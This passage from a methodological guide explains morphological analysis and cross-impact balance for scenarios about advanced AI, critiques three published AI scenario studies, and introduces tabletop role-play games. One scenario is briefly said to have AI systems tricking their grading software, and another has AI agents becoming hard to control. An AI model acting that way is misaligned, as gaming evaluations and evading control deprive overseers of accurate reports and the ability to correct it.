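An empirical exclusion depends on what people know about the world. Ritchey's example is a Japanese study of disaster planning, which ruled out the pair "earthquake" and "prevent the hazard" because nobody can yet prevent earthquakes. The ministry's exclusion of full inspection with public weights is also empirical and could become outdated. If chips one day reported which models they were running, inspectors might be able to find the copies. The group should write down the assumption behind each empirical exclusion and revisit it when the technology changes.

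A normative exclusion means that two states ought not to go together. In a Swedish study of accidents with hazardous materials, fire chiefs and engineers ruled out supplying specialised equipment to rescue services whose staff were not trained to use it. The services could have bought the equipment, but it would have wasted money.

The fire chiefs were designing an organisation, so they could prevent a bad arrangement by not adopting it. A ministry cannot make a bad future go away by leaving it out of a table. Suppose its participants rule out "no agreement" with "public weights" because they find that world intolerable. Three configurations disappear, and nobody tests the inspectorate against conditions it may well have to face. Ritchey allows normative exclusions if the group labels them clearly. That suits tables of options, where someone can choose. In a table of futures, only logical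 contradictions and serious empirical implausibility justify removing anything. The group can still record its dislike of a pair in a note. (Parameters that the participants themselves decide are a mixed case.)

Ritchey uses an intermediate mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. He thinks three levels are normally sufficient, since a finer scale would imply more precision than anyone's knowledge supports. A group can then make two lists of the remaining configurations, one that excludes the intermediate pairs and one that allows them. If the ministry gave the intermediate mark to the pairing of full inspection with public weights, the strict list would have 22 configurations and the lenient one 24. The two extra futures are worth a few minutes' discussion, because someone in the room evidently thinks they could happen.

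### What pairs miss

Three conditions can be impossible together even though any two of them are compatible. Suppose a developer has $2 billion to spend and is considering three projects that cost $1 billion each: a larger training run, better protection for its weights and a longer round of safety testing. Each project is a parameter with two states, funded and not funded, which gives eight configurations and twelve pairs of states to check. All twelve pairs are compatible, because the developer can afford any two projects. The configuration with all three funded therefore passes the assessment, although it costs $3 billion.

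The same thing can happen wherever several parameters draw on one limited resource, such as electricity or skilled staff. A group could also judge every triple of states, but this soon takes as much work as judging every configuration. Four parameters with four states each have 256 triples and 256 configurations. It is easier to combine the three projects into one parameter with seven states (no project, any one of the three, or any two), which excludes the impossible combination from the start. Where the limit is harder to foresee, the group has to check each surviving configuration as a whole. Voros describes both excluding triples and removing individual configurations that look incoherent on closer inspection.

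In his own study, Voros excluded no pairs in advance. He called his subject uncharted territory, where unknown relationships may exist, and preferred to examine each configuration before rejecting it. Someone planning for radically transformative AI could make the same argument, since much of what officials know about inspections or arms races comes from a world without it. But nobody will read thousands of configurations, and the unread ones drop out without anyone giving a reason. A sensible compromise is to remove logical contradictions at once and list separately the configurations that fail on empirical grounds, so that a sceptic can bring one back.

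### Cross-impact balance

Cross-consistency assessment finds combinations that could exist but cannot show whether they would last. The main alternative, *cross-impact balance*, looks for combinations whose states sustain one another. Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. The group still lists parameters and states, but then scores how strongly each state promotes or inhibits each state of every other parameter, usually from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes). The direction of influence matters, because an agreement may slow a race more than a race weakens an agreement.

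To test a configuration, take one parameter at a time. For each state it could be in, add up the scores that the state receives from the chosen states of all the other parameters:

T(s) = the sum, over every other parameter, of the score that its chosen state gives to state s

The configuration is stable, or "consistent" in the method's terms, if the chosen state of every parameter has the highest total among that parameter's states or ties for the highest.

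Take two parameters with two states each. An agreement to limit AI development is absent or in force, and developers are racing or restrained. A group might give these scores:

| Influence of | on Absent | on In force | on Racing | on Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | | | +2 | −2 |
| In force | | | −2 | +2 |
| Racing | +1 | −1 | | |
| Restrained | −1 | +1 | | |

The combination of no agreement and racing developers is stable. Racing contributes +1 to Absent and −1 to In force, so Absent has the higher total. Absent contributes +2 to Racing and −2 to Restrained, so Racing also has the higher total. The combination of an agreement in force and restrained developers is stable for the same reason.

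Combining an agreement with racing developers is unstable. Racing still favours Absent over In force, by +1 to −1, and the agreement favours restraint over racing, so both chosen states score lower than their alternatives. Restraint without an agreement is unstable for the same reason, which leaves two stable configurations out of four.

With only two parameters, each total is a single score, but a third parameter adds a second score to each total. If a serious accident gives Restrained +3 and Racing −3, then even without an agreement Restrained has −2 + 3 = 1 and Racing has 2 − 3 = −1. Developers would hold back, and the configuration with no agreement and racing would no longer be stable.

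The result can depend on a few judgements. Suppose another group thinks a race alarms governments into signing an agreement, while restraint makes an agreement seem unnecessary. That group would reverse the signs in the bottom two rows, leaving no stable configuration. A race leads to an agreement, the agreement leads to restraint, restraint lets the agreement lapse, and the race resumes. Both groups' accounts of arms control are believable, and they differ only on how governments react to a race or to restraint.

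Cross-impact balance usually eliminates many more configurations than the pair check would. In Weimer-Jehle's teaching example, an imaginary country called Somewhereland, 10 of 486 configurations are consistent. For planners who worry about AI, though, the discarded configurations may be the important ones. An agreement that developers are secretly breaking is unstable on the first group's scores, yet it could last two years and do great harm in that time. A cross-consistency assessment would keep it, because an agreement and a race can coexist. Ross and Ross acknowledge a related limitation, that current versions of the method identify states in which a system settles and don't explicitly model abrupt breaks from one regime to another. Radically transformative AI might well be such a break. The method is more useful for asking which arrangements would last once in place.

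Cross-impact balance analysis also takes more work, because each pair of states needs a score in both directions. The 15 three-state factors in Ross and Ross's German energy study require 1,890 scores, compared with 945 judgements in a cross-consistency assessment. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains the free ScenarioWizard software for the calculations, but people have to supply the scores.

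### Collecting the judgements

At a minute per cell, eight parameters with four states each take seven and a half hours to assess. A group can shorten the work by leaving unconnected blocks open, or by giving each block to the people who know the subject. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* also accepts literature reviews and experienced estimation as sources of scores, so not every judgement has to come from a meeting. But discussion reveals more easily than a questionnaire that people mean different things by the same words.

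Ritchey recommends a facilitator with no stake in the problem, who turns each cell into a precise question. For the ministry, one question would be "If two host states inspect every site in each other's territory that runs a leading model, can anyone still download the best model's weights?" The group first asks whether the question makes sense. Often it doesn't, for example because one person took "site" to mean a laboratory and another included any rented server. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually exposes vague concepts, and the group has to redefine its states. If the group judges two neighbouring states identically in every cell, he suggests merging them.

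The ministry could merge "two hosts" with "three or more", since the matrix treats them alike. But it might keep them separate, because an inspectorate with one foreign counterpart would work differently from one with five. Two states of a factor should differ either in which states of other factors they can coexist with or in what the plan must do about them.

When a state is incompatible with every state of another parameter, that other parameter is usually missing an option. Suppose the ministry added a parameter for who carries out the inspections, with the states "an international body" and "the host countries". The state "no agreement" would be incompatible with both, so it would disappear from the table unless the ministry also added "nobody" as an option.

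The note-taker should write down the reason for each judgement as the group makes it, because people forget reasons quickly and outsiders will question both the pairs the group allowed and those it ruled out. A doubtful "yes" therefore needs an example of how the two states could coexist. Ritchey's workshops leave out top managers, who tend to dominate the discussion. When a pair depends on a decision above the group's level, the group marks the cell and refers it to those managers.

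A cross-consistency assessment makes it easy to preserve dissent, which the records of expert panels tend to leave out. The note-taker records next to each disputed cell who disagreed, why, and what evidence would change their mind. A majority vote is a poor way to settle the dispute. If one participant can describe a concrete way two states could coexist, and nobody can show what is wrong with it, the pair should stay. Removing a possible configuration may leave a gap in the plan, which is worse than spending some time reading an impossible one.

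Averaging experts' scores can hide a disagreement. Suppose half the ministry's experts hold the first group's view of how a race affects an agreement, and half hold the second's. Their scores of +1 and −1 average to zero, so Absent and In force tie. Since ties pass, the averaged matrix yields the same two stable futures as the first group's, even though half the experts believe that neither is stable. Weimer-Jehle discusses several ways of handling dissent, including an ensemble evaluation, which analyses each expert's matrix separately and keeps the scenarios that are consistent in at least a set number of them. The ministry would only need to report both results and explain that they differ because the two groups disagree about how governments respond to a race.

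Each person may also be unsure of their own scores. In the German study, the simulated panel gave each score a confidence code from 1 to 5, which set the size of the random changes made to that score. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the least confident scores and 0.2 for the most confident. A human panel could use the same codes. A future that stays stable under nearly all such changes doesn't depend on a few uncertain scores, but it still depends on the choice of parameters and on judgements that the whole panel confidently gets wrong.

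### From 22 configurations to four stories

Weimer-Jehle observes that most users want three to six clearly different scenarios. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advises analysts to examine many scenarios and report few. The ministry has 22 configurations but time for only four stories, so it can start by grouping the configurations by what each would require of the inspectorate.

| Group | Configurations | What the inspectorate would mainly have to do | Skeleton chosen |
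|---|---|---|---|
| Held, without full inspection | 6 | Get inside the developers' own sites | One host, None, Held |
| Copied, without full inspection | 6 | Prepare for a model in unknown hands | Two hosts, Promised, Copied |
| Public | 6 | Watch how people use models, since it can't control who has them | Three or more, None, Public |
| Inspected | 4 | Check foreign sites and receive foreign inspectors | Three or more, Inspected, Held |

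Together, the groups contain all 22 configurations. From each group, the ministry can choose a configuration that differs as much as possible from the others it has chosen. A simple way to measure the distance between two configurations is to count the parameters on which they differ. Any two of the four skeletons here differ on at least two of the three parameters. For larger tables, Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure for selecting scenarios that are far apart, which keeps participants from choosing four versions of the future they favour.

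This measure treats all differences as equal, so a change from two host states to three counts as much as a change from secret weights to public ones. Few people would consider those changes equally important, so the ministry has to decide which differences matter. The grouping is also a judgement. Defence officials might have grouped the same 22 configurations by the number of host states and ended up with different stories. A group with six configurations is not necessarily more likely than one with four, because the counts depend on how finely the ministry divided its parameters. The procedure is systematic only up to the list of surviving configurations, and whoever chooses from that list has a good deal of influence over what the plan will have to withstand. The ministry should therefore publish the full list with its reasons for choosing these four, so that critics can propose a fifth.

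Each skeleton describes conditions on one date, and a writer has to explain how they came about. The story for the second might begin in year two, when both host states promise limits but fail to agree on inspections. In year five a contractor sells one developer's weights to a company in a third country, and the developer confirms the loss months later. Each host suspects the other of arranging the theft. By year eight the inspectorate can enter every domestic laboratory, but it does not know who is running the stolen model.

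Details added to improve the story can change its configuration. If the company posts the weights online, the scenario moves to "public" and duplicates another story, so someone should check each draft against the table. Cross-impact balance scores help with the plot because they show which conditions influence the others most. In the first group's scores, the lack of an agreement promotes the race more strongly than the race prevents an agreement, so a writer would probably open with the failed negotiations. But Ross and Ross caution that passing the consistency test doesn't guarantee a coherent narrative.

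The people who judge the pairs don't have to write the scenarios. Tori, te Boveldt and Keseru, in *Building scenarios for urban mobility in 2030*, used cross-impact balance to produce raw scenarios, then held creative workshops to turn them into narratives and pictures. They did this in five cities in parallel, with three scenarios for each. td-net's *Scenario integration*, a workshop guide from a Swiss network for research across disciplines, allows a full day of joint work for a reasonably complete draft. All the scenarios should use the same variables and the same level of abstraction. If one story follows a single family and another follows the world economy, readers will compare the writing instead of the futures. Before the workshop ends, participants should also agree who will finish the texts, since that person will settle many small questions the group left open.

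## Morphological studies of advanced AI, checked step by step

The ministry's table was a made-up example with only 27 configurations. Three groups have used the same method on real questions about advanced AI, with tables of 32, 512 and more than 15 million configurations. Each group published enough of its work for readers to redo part of it and see which results follow from the table and which depend on the people who filled it in.

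### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents them as year-by-year stories, and a separate account documents the method in unusual detail.

The staff began with 25 candidate parameters. A parameter qualified if a change in it could alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. They then kept nine core parameters that they judged to be as causally independent of one another as possible, and set the others aside as "upstream" (mainly causes of the core parameters) or "downstream" (mainly consequences). The published lists contain nine core, ten upstream and three downstream parameters, three fewer than the original 25.

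Some of the factors set aside are important. The Centre for Future Generations classed information security at AI companies as upstream because it mainly affects whether powerful models leak and whether China catches up. It also classed a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan as upstream. Yet theft of weights or secrets was among the most common events in the *Intelligence Rising* games, and an invasion of Taiwan occurs in one of the Centre's own endings. Factors left out of the table can still appear in the scenarios, but only where a writer chooses to include them.

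Each of the nine remaining parameters has two states, yes and no.

| Parameter | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | Agents could speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
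| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a 3 per cent change in an election result |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that makes AI systems share their goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
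| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict AI development above some threshold |

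Two states per parameter keep the table manageable, with 2⁹ = 512 configurations instead of the 19,683 that three states would produce. But "no" then covers a wide range of situations. A strict pact between the United States and China alone counts as no agreement, as does a world in which nobody is negotiating.

Most of the definitions give a clear test, but the one for "powerful" open-weight models will date quickly. The Centre for Future Generations identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the largest training run of 2024, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Even in its slowest scenario, the largest run initially grows 2.5 times a year, reaching 1.15 × 10²⁷ in 2025, which is already over the threshold. By 2030, when the Centre thinks runs of 10²⁹ may be feasible, an open-weight model could count as "powerful" with a hundredth of the computation used to train the best closed model. A test relative to the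 best current model, like the ministry's definition of a leading model, would stay meaningful for longer.

### Four rules leave 210 configurations

The staff next looked for pairs and triplets of states that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. They published the four exclusions listed here, but not the running count in the last column.

| Combination ruled out | Reason given | Configurations left |
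|---|---|---|
| No automated R&D and no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI does not become highly capable | 384 |
| Escalating rivalry without automated R&D | Governments would probably not make AI a security priority without very rapid gains | 320 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | 240 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement | The two cannot both hold unless countries coordinate | 210 |

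The total is easy to check because the rules divide the parameters into separate groups. The rules allow five of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry. They also allow seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, and three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. No rule applies to economically useful agents, so both states of that parameter remain possible. Multiplying these counts gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

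Two of the rules appear to contain slips. The definition of a narrow US lead is "less than" a year, but the explanation of the last rule describes it as "at least" a year. "Less than" must be the intended wording, because an American front-runner is by definition a year ahead of everyone, including China, which contradicts a narrow lead. With an agreement in place, the front-runner could be an international consortium, and the contradiction disappears. If "at least" were correct, the rule would forbid an ordinary future in which one American company is a year ahead of the world.

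The other error is in the open-weight rule. According to its explanation, the staff excluded powerful open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse, which should mean the case where guardrails are sufficient. The printed values instead exclude the case where guardrails fail. The published stories fit the explanation, since one ending, Decentralised Mayhem, is about criminals using an open-weight model. Neither error affects the count. Under either the explanations or the printed values, the first rule removes one combination of eight and the open-weight rule removes one of four, leaving 210 configurations.

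The reasons behind the rules matter more than the slips. Taken literally, the first rule means that alignment is solved in every future where AI fails to automate its own research. The staff argued only that alignment would matter less in those futures. In the Plateau scenario, where progress stalls, AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them, which doesn't look like solved alignment. Merging the two alignment states in these futures would have produced the same count without implying that alignment had been solved.

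A different objection to the rivalry rule is that governments can race towards something nobody has yet achieved. The rule allows the Arms Race scenario, in which a state-backed training run produces the leap in automation, because a configuration records only whether things have happened, not their order. But it would exclude a race that spent tens of billions without ever reaching automated R&D, an outcome a finance ministry might want to consider.

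The last rule does not account for a Chinese lead, and the table has no separate state for one. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer would still, read literally, be "less than a year ahead", so the rule would rule out this future unless there is an agreement. If a narrow lead has to be an actual lead, a Chinese lead falls under "no", the same state as a wide American lead.

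Only two of the four rules concern what could happen. The other two, on alignment and open weights, concern relevance, and the Centre for Future Generations says it dropped benign open-weight futures "not because it is unlikely". Without the two relevance rules, 336 configurations would remain instead of 210. Of those 210, 84 combine automated AI R&D with no economically useful agents, so AI triples the pace of AI research but cannot reliably do a six-step office task. A fifth rule could have excluded this combination. AI abilities are uneven enough to make it conceivable, but the Centre should have argued for keeping it.

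### From 210 configurations to five scenarios

The staff then grouped the remaining configurations into about ten storylines by discussing which clusters policymakers would most need to see. For example, they defined a cluster about competition between the United States and China by automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Under the four rules, 24 configurations share those three states. Where the staff judged that varying the other parameters wouldn't change what the story meant for policy, they folded the variations into other scenarios. The cluster's description still has a placeholder, "parameters = …", where the full set of values should be.

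The rules reduced the table by a factor of about 2.4. The staff then grouped the remaining configurations through discussion, which reduced them by a factor of 21. Most of the narrowing therefore came from a step that outsiders cannot repeat. The Centre for Future Generations describes its evaluation as heuristic and says the method may not transfer to other studies. It doesn't say whether the four rules are the complete list, so the staff may have discarded more configurations before grouping.

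Outside experts saw a first draft in September 2024 and gave structured feedback that November. By then, the staff had chosen the parameters and storylines. The group included academics, civil-society researchers and people from government, but nobody with a direct industry affiliation. The stated number of experts is 20, but the list has 18 names, including three of the Centre's own senior fellows. The difference may be because nobody listed is identified with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation thanked for contributing several experts.

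The drafts had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. These experts argued that it might instead settle into a long, cautious rivalry between blocs, so the Arms Race scenario now has both endings. The staff also revised an ending of the Take-off scenario after Chinese developers released strong open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, but these late revisions had no structured outside review.

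The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate the market. In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development. Arms Race involves state-backed competition, and in Take-off, automated research leads to superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a summary for readers, sorts the scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Özcan and colleagues concede that these two axes are "not precisely defined". The staff had chosen morphological analysis to get beyond two-axis frameworks, so it is a little disappointing that the summary returns to one. The account of the method doesn't list the nine states behind each ending, so a reader can't trace an ending back to the table.

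The staff decided not to attach likelihoods to the scenarios, because they wanted readers to take each possibility seriously and look at the decisions leading to it. The summary still lists as a key takeaway that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, and a press release has the headline *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The argument for this is that even today's systems would change work and culture once enough people used them. That may well be right, but the scenarios add no evidence for it, since the staff selected them for their relevance to policy and would probably have thrown out an uneventful future.

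The graphs that accompany the stories contain another estimate. To show how far AI automates its own research, the Centre for Future Generations used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the best score in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, the Centre gave Take-off, its fastest scenario, a score of 1.21, which was the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. On that measure and for that year, the scenarios are therefore not spread evenly around what forecasters expected, though readers may assume they are, even without stated probabilities.

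### A survey instead of a panel

Kilian and colleagues, at the National Intelligence University in the United States, thought one small panel was not enough for a subject with so much controversy and so little settled knowledge. They sent a survey to university groups, AI companies, organisations concerned with existential risk and analysts of emerging technology, and also recruited through AI alignment forums. Respondents included people at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers received 79 completed surveys on how likely various conditions were and 42 on how much impact each would have, which many people found harder to judge. They report no response rate, and recruiting through alignment forums probably brought in people who worry about AI more than most researchers do.

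Their table has 14 "dimensions" (parameters) and, by their account, 47 "conditions" (states), which yield 15,116,544 configurations. The printed multiplication has four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

The product is correct, but the conditions add up to 16 + 30 = 46, not 47, and the definitions and results also list 46. A 47th condition in one of the smaller dimensions would have raised the product to 20,155,392. The miscount is harmless, but the overlapping definitions are more serious. One condition places the arrival of high-level machine intelligence before 2040 and the next places it between 2035 and 2070, so a respondent who expected it in 2037 could choose either.

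Respondents rated every condition separately. They gave the highest impact rating, 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, to a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes from human level to superintelligence within days or less, but rated its likelihood at 0.45. An AI arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood. These ratings are useful as a record of opinion in 2022. The paper often writes them as percentages, but they are not probabilities. The likelihoods of the three arrival periods (0.42, 0.66 and 0.43) add up to 1.51, and the probabilities of separate periods cannot add up to more than 1.

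### Why an average is not a joint probability

Kilian and colleagues turned ratings of single conditions into scenarios by pairing the conditions and averaging their scores. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a moderately fast, competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53.

That figure says little about how likely the two are to occur together. Suppose one event has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The average is 0.5, but both can't happen more often than the rarer one does, so their joint probability is at most 0.1. It could also be zero, if the second event happens only when the first doesn't. In general:

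P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

When the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The joint probability of two events is at most the smaller of their individual probabilities, and the average of the two is at least that large. Averaging therefore overstates the joint probability unless the events are equally likely and always occur together. In the researchers' own example, the average is 0.53, but the joint probability can be at most 0.51.

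Averaging can also rank an impossible pair above a consistent one. In the survey's definitions, "low capability" means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was, which contradicts a fast takeoff to superintelligence. That pair still has an average likelihood of 0.36, while low capability and a slow transition, which fit together well, average only 0.30. Averaging doesn't identify the impossible pair, so someone has to find it and remove it by hand.

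The proper calculation needs a different question, namely how likely B would be if A had happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If A has a probability of 0.9, and B has a probability of 0.05 given A, the probability of both is 0.045. But this approach requires a question for each pair of conditions from different dimensions. The 46 conditions form 981 such pairs, and nobody would answer that many questions about a hypothetical world. The ordinary cross-consistency assessment is more modest and more practical.

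It is unclear how much of that assessment took place here. The paper describes removing inconsistent pairs, but its only example is a condition paired with itself, and it doesn't list the others. It reports 1,120 pairs in the final model, which is more than the 981 available and more than the 1,081 that even 47 conditions could form if pairs within a dimension counted. Either the model includes some pairs more than once or the total is wrong.

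The researchers grouped pairs with similar scores using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the points, which here were the pairs. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Two pairs can have the same impact and likelihood but describe worlds that could not coexist, so a cluster alone is not a scenario. Kilian and colleagues chose four clusters, matched conditions to them and wrote a story for each.

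| Scenario | What happens | Expected arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI develops slowly and misuse is the main risk | After more than 40 years |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt | In 20 to 40 years |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many interacting AI agents become hard to control | In 20 to 40 years |
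| Emergence | A secret programme in an Asian arms race produces a fast takeoff | Within 20 years |

The scenarios become more severe from first to last, as expected from a procedure that sorts conditions partly by impact. Such sorting makes it hard to produce a future that mixes good and bad, such as a fast takeoff under strong international governance. Some mixing does occur (Accelerating Change has fairly good safety standards), but the paper also describes Shadow Intelligent Networks as a low-capability future, although its central condition involves systems that reach human and superhuman ability.

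The survey would have been more useful at an earlier stage. Ratings of impact and likelihood can help a group decide which factors to include in its table, and anyone can use the published averages for this. The averages can't show which combinations are internally consistent, because no respondent was asked about that.

### Thirty-two combinations for a government

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a much smaller table. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents scenarios the office developed in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed through workshops and review.

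Desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties by the report's count, though its table lists 28. The team merged them into five parameters (capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation) and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A pairwise check for implausible or incoherent combinations left 13. Experts voted on these, and five became scenarios. GO-Science does not print the excluded combinations or the votes, so readers cannot recompute the reduction to 13 or to five.

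Merging so many factors also left some combinations out. In the "higher use" outcome, people rely on AI every day, companies disclose where they use it, and the public approves. In the other outcome, none of these is true. A country where people use AI heavily but resent it fits neither. The team called the two-outcome scheme "unrealistically binary" and later restored some detail by scoring each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

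| Scenario | Open access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation between countries | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both scenarios with open access are unsafe, and all three with controlled access are fairly safe. An official who used this set to test a rule against open models would find danger wherever models were open, but this pattern results from how the scenarios were selected. The report also concludes that stronger international collaboration looks like a sound investment because all the scenarios are harder to manage without it. That may be true, but cooperation never rises above 3, so the set contains no highly cooperative scenario for comparison.

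The scenarios were partly gloomy by design. GO-Science left out new UK government policies so that officials could add their own and see what changed, and it excluded largely favourable futures because most of its experts thought those would require intervention. It recommends using the scenarios to work back from a desired future, try a policy in each scenario, and expose plans to sudden shocks. A research company also showed the scenarios to members of the public, who ranked safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. They saw the scenarios only after the experts had chosen them, and GO-Science admits that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been.

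GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces the earlier set, which it reports that departments across government had used and regularly asked for. This demand shows that officials found the scenarios usable, but not that policies improved. After peer review, the new edition separates job losses from the use of AI, because a country can adopt AI widely without replacing many workers. Six parameters with two extremes each would make 64 combinations, but the office reports no new count or vote. It rewrote the scenarios around the revised parameters and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. The new edition still does not assess how likely the scenarios are.

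The capability scale has also changed, so a 1 in the new set isn't comparable with a 1 in the old. A 1 now describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The link between openness and danger is weaker in the new set, because the Take-Off scenario combines restricted access with poor security. But Open Frontier, which scores 5 for access, scores only 2 for security.

### Where the judgement entered

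| | Centre for Future Generations | Kilian and colleagues | GO-Science, first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 9 parameters, 512 configurations | 14 parameters, 15,116,544 configurations | 5 parameters, 32 configurations |
| What readers can check | Definitions, four exclusion rules, most reviewers' names | Definitions, average ratings, the formula for pairs | Definitions, extremes, final scores |
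| What they can't check | Which configurations each story represents | Which pairs the researchers removed | Which combinations the team removed, and how experts voted |
| What outsiders did | Commented on drafts | Rated finished conditions one at a time | Helped to find the uncertainties, voted on the shortlist and reviewed the results |
| Largest act of judgement | Grouping 210 configurations into about ten stories | Building four stories from clusters of scores | Merging 27 uncertainties into five, then the vote |

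The think tank was the most open about its rules, so its mistakes are the easiest to find. GO-Science gave outsiders the most influence, since its experts could propose a missing factor before the table was fixed. The survey's respondents were the most varied group but had the least influence, because they could neither add a condition nor object to a combination. None of the three tested whether a second group would choose different futures from the same table.

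Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor GO-Science offers a scenario in which very powerful models are freely available and safeguards hold. A ministry using either set to decide whether to restrict open-weight models might therefore overrate the restriction. The Centre's set is easy to repair because its rules are published. Dropping the open-weight exclusion restores 70 configurations, and the ministry could write up one of them as an eleventh ending before testing its policy.

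## Running a role-play in which players' choices decide the outcome

A written scenario doesn't change in response to the policy officials test in it. If the ministry's inspectorate demands entry to a laboratory, the developer in the story can't move its next training run abroad unless the writer planned for that. In a role-play, someone plays the developer and may well move the run. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) consider the method suitable under three conditions: the outcome depends on several actors' decisions, nobody knows the full range of choices open to them, and large organisations may have to work together. All three hold for the ministry's second scenario, in which two host states have promised limits and a third party has a copy of the best model's weights.

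### Choices to make before the first turn

The usual format is a *tabletop exercise*, a role-play that a facilitator runs in turns. The organisers first choose the actors. The ministry needs to include at least its own inspectorate, a developer, the other host state and the company that bought the stolen weights.

Every player also needs something to do. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* contains a game designer's notes on a test of *The Endgame*, a three-round AI game for about 40 people. An earlier version included the European Union, whose players apparently found little to do. In the test, the three people playing "the public" complained for two rounds and then tried to overthrow the American government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in the early, free-form games of *Intelligence Rising*, actors had few moves and seldom changed the result unless they did advanced AI research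 or governed those who did.

The game should open just before a decision. For the ministry, that could be the morning the developer confirms the theft. Players also need to know what their actors want. Avin and colleagues noticed that many people have some idea what an American president cares about but not what the head of an AI laboratory does all day. In some early games, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role.

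The amount of game time each turn covers determines which problems players can respond to. In a two-year turn, a government can pass a law and a company can build a data centre, but a cyberattack is over before players make their next decision. In a one-week turn, players have to deal with the attack using the staff and legal powers they already have. A ministry would learn more about its inspectorate's emergency powers if the turns were short, and more about its recruitment if they were long.

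Players can then choose moves from a menu or write their own orders, and a limit on the number of orders forces them to set priorities. To keep players realistic but not too cautious, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

Organisers also decide what the teams know about one another. If teams move one after another, the last can respond to everyone else, so many games have them commit to their orders at the same time. Teams that can keep some orders secret can cheat on an agreement, which matters if the plan relies on one.

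Someone then has to decide what results from the players' orders, a step called *adjudication*. The game may end after a fixed number of turns or when a certain event occurs. Players who know which turn is the last can break a promise without facing the consequences, so it may be better not to announce the last turn.

In Avin and colleagues' format, the facilitator opens the debrief by revealing all hidden information. Each participant then assesses how well their actor met its own goals, says what surprised them, and records any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. These disagreements are the main check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

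### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* has existed in several versions. The rules described here are mostly those of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, with some details from an undated players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. Two teams play states and two play companies, which in the briefing are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A team usually has two or three people. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge says on its *Intelligence Rising* web page that each round represents two years, and that a session takes about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years.

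In each round the teams negotiate, then commit to their orders without seeing anyone else's. Each team writes two policy actions in its own words and must make at least one of them public. It also assigns all its AI "talent" (a stock of research capacity) to projects, either publicly or secretly. With only two policy actions, a team has to choose which issues to address. A government that uses one on Taiwan and the other on an election has none left for AI safety.

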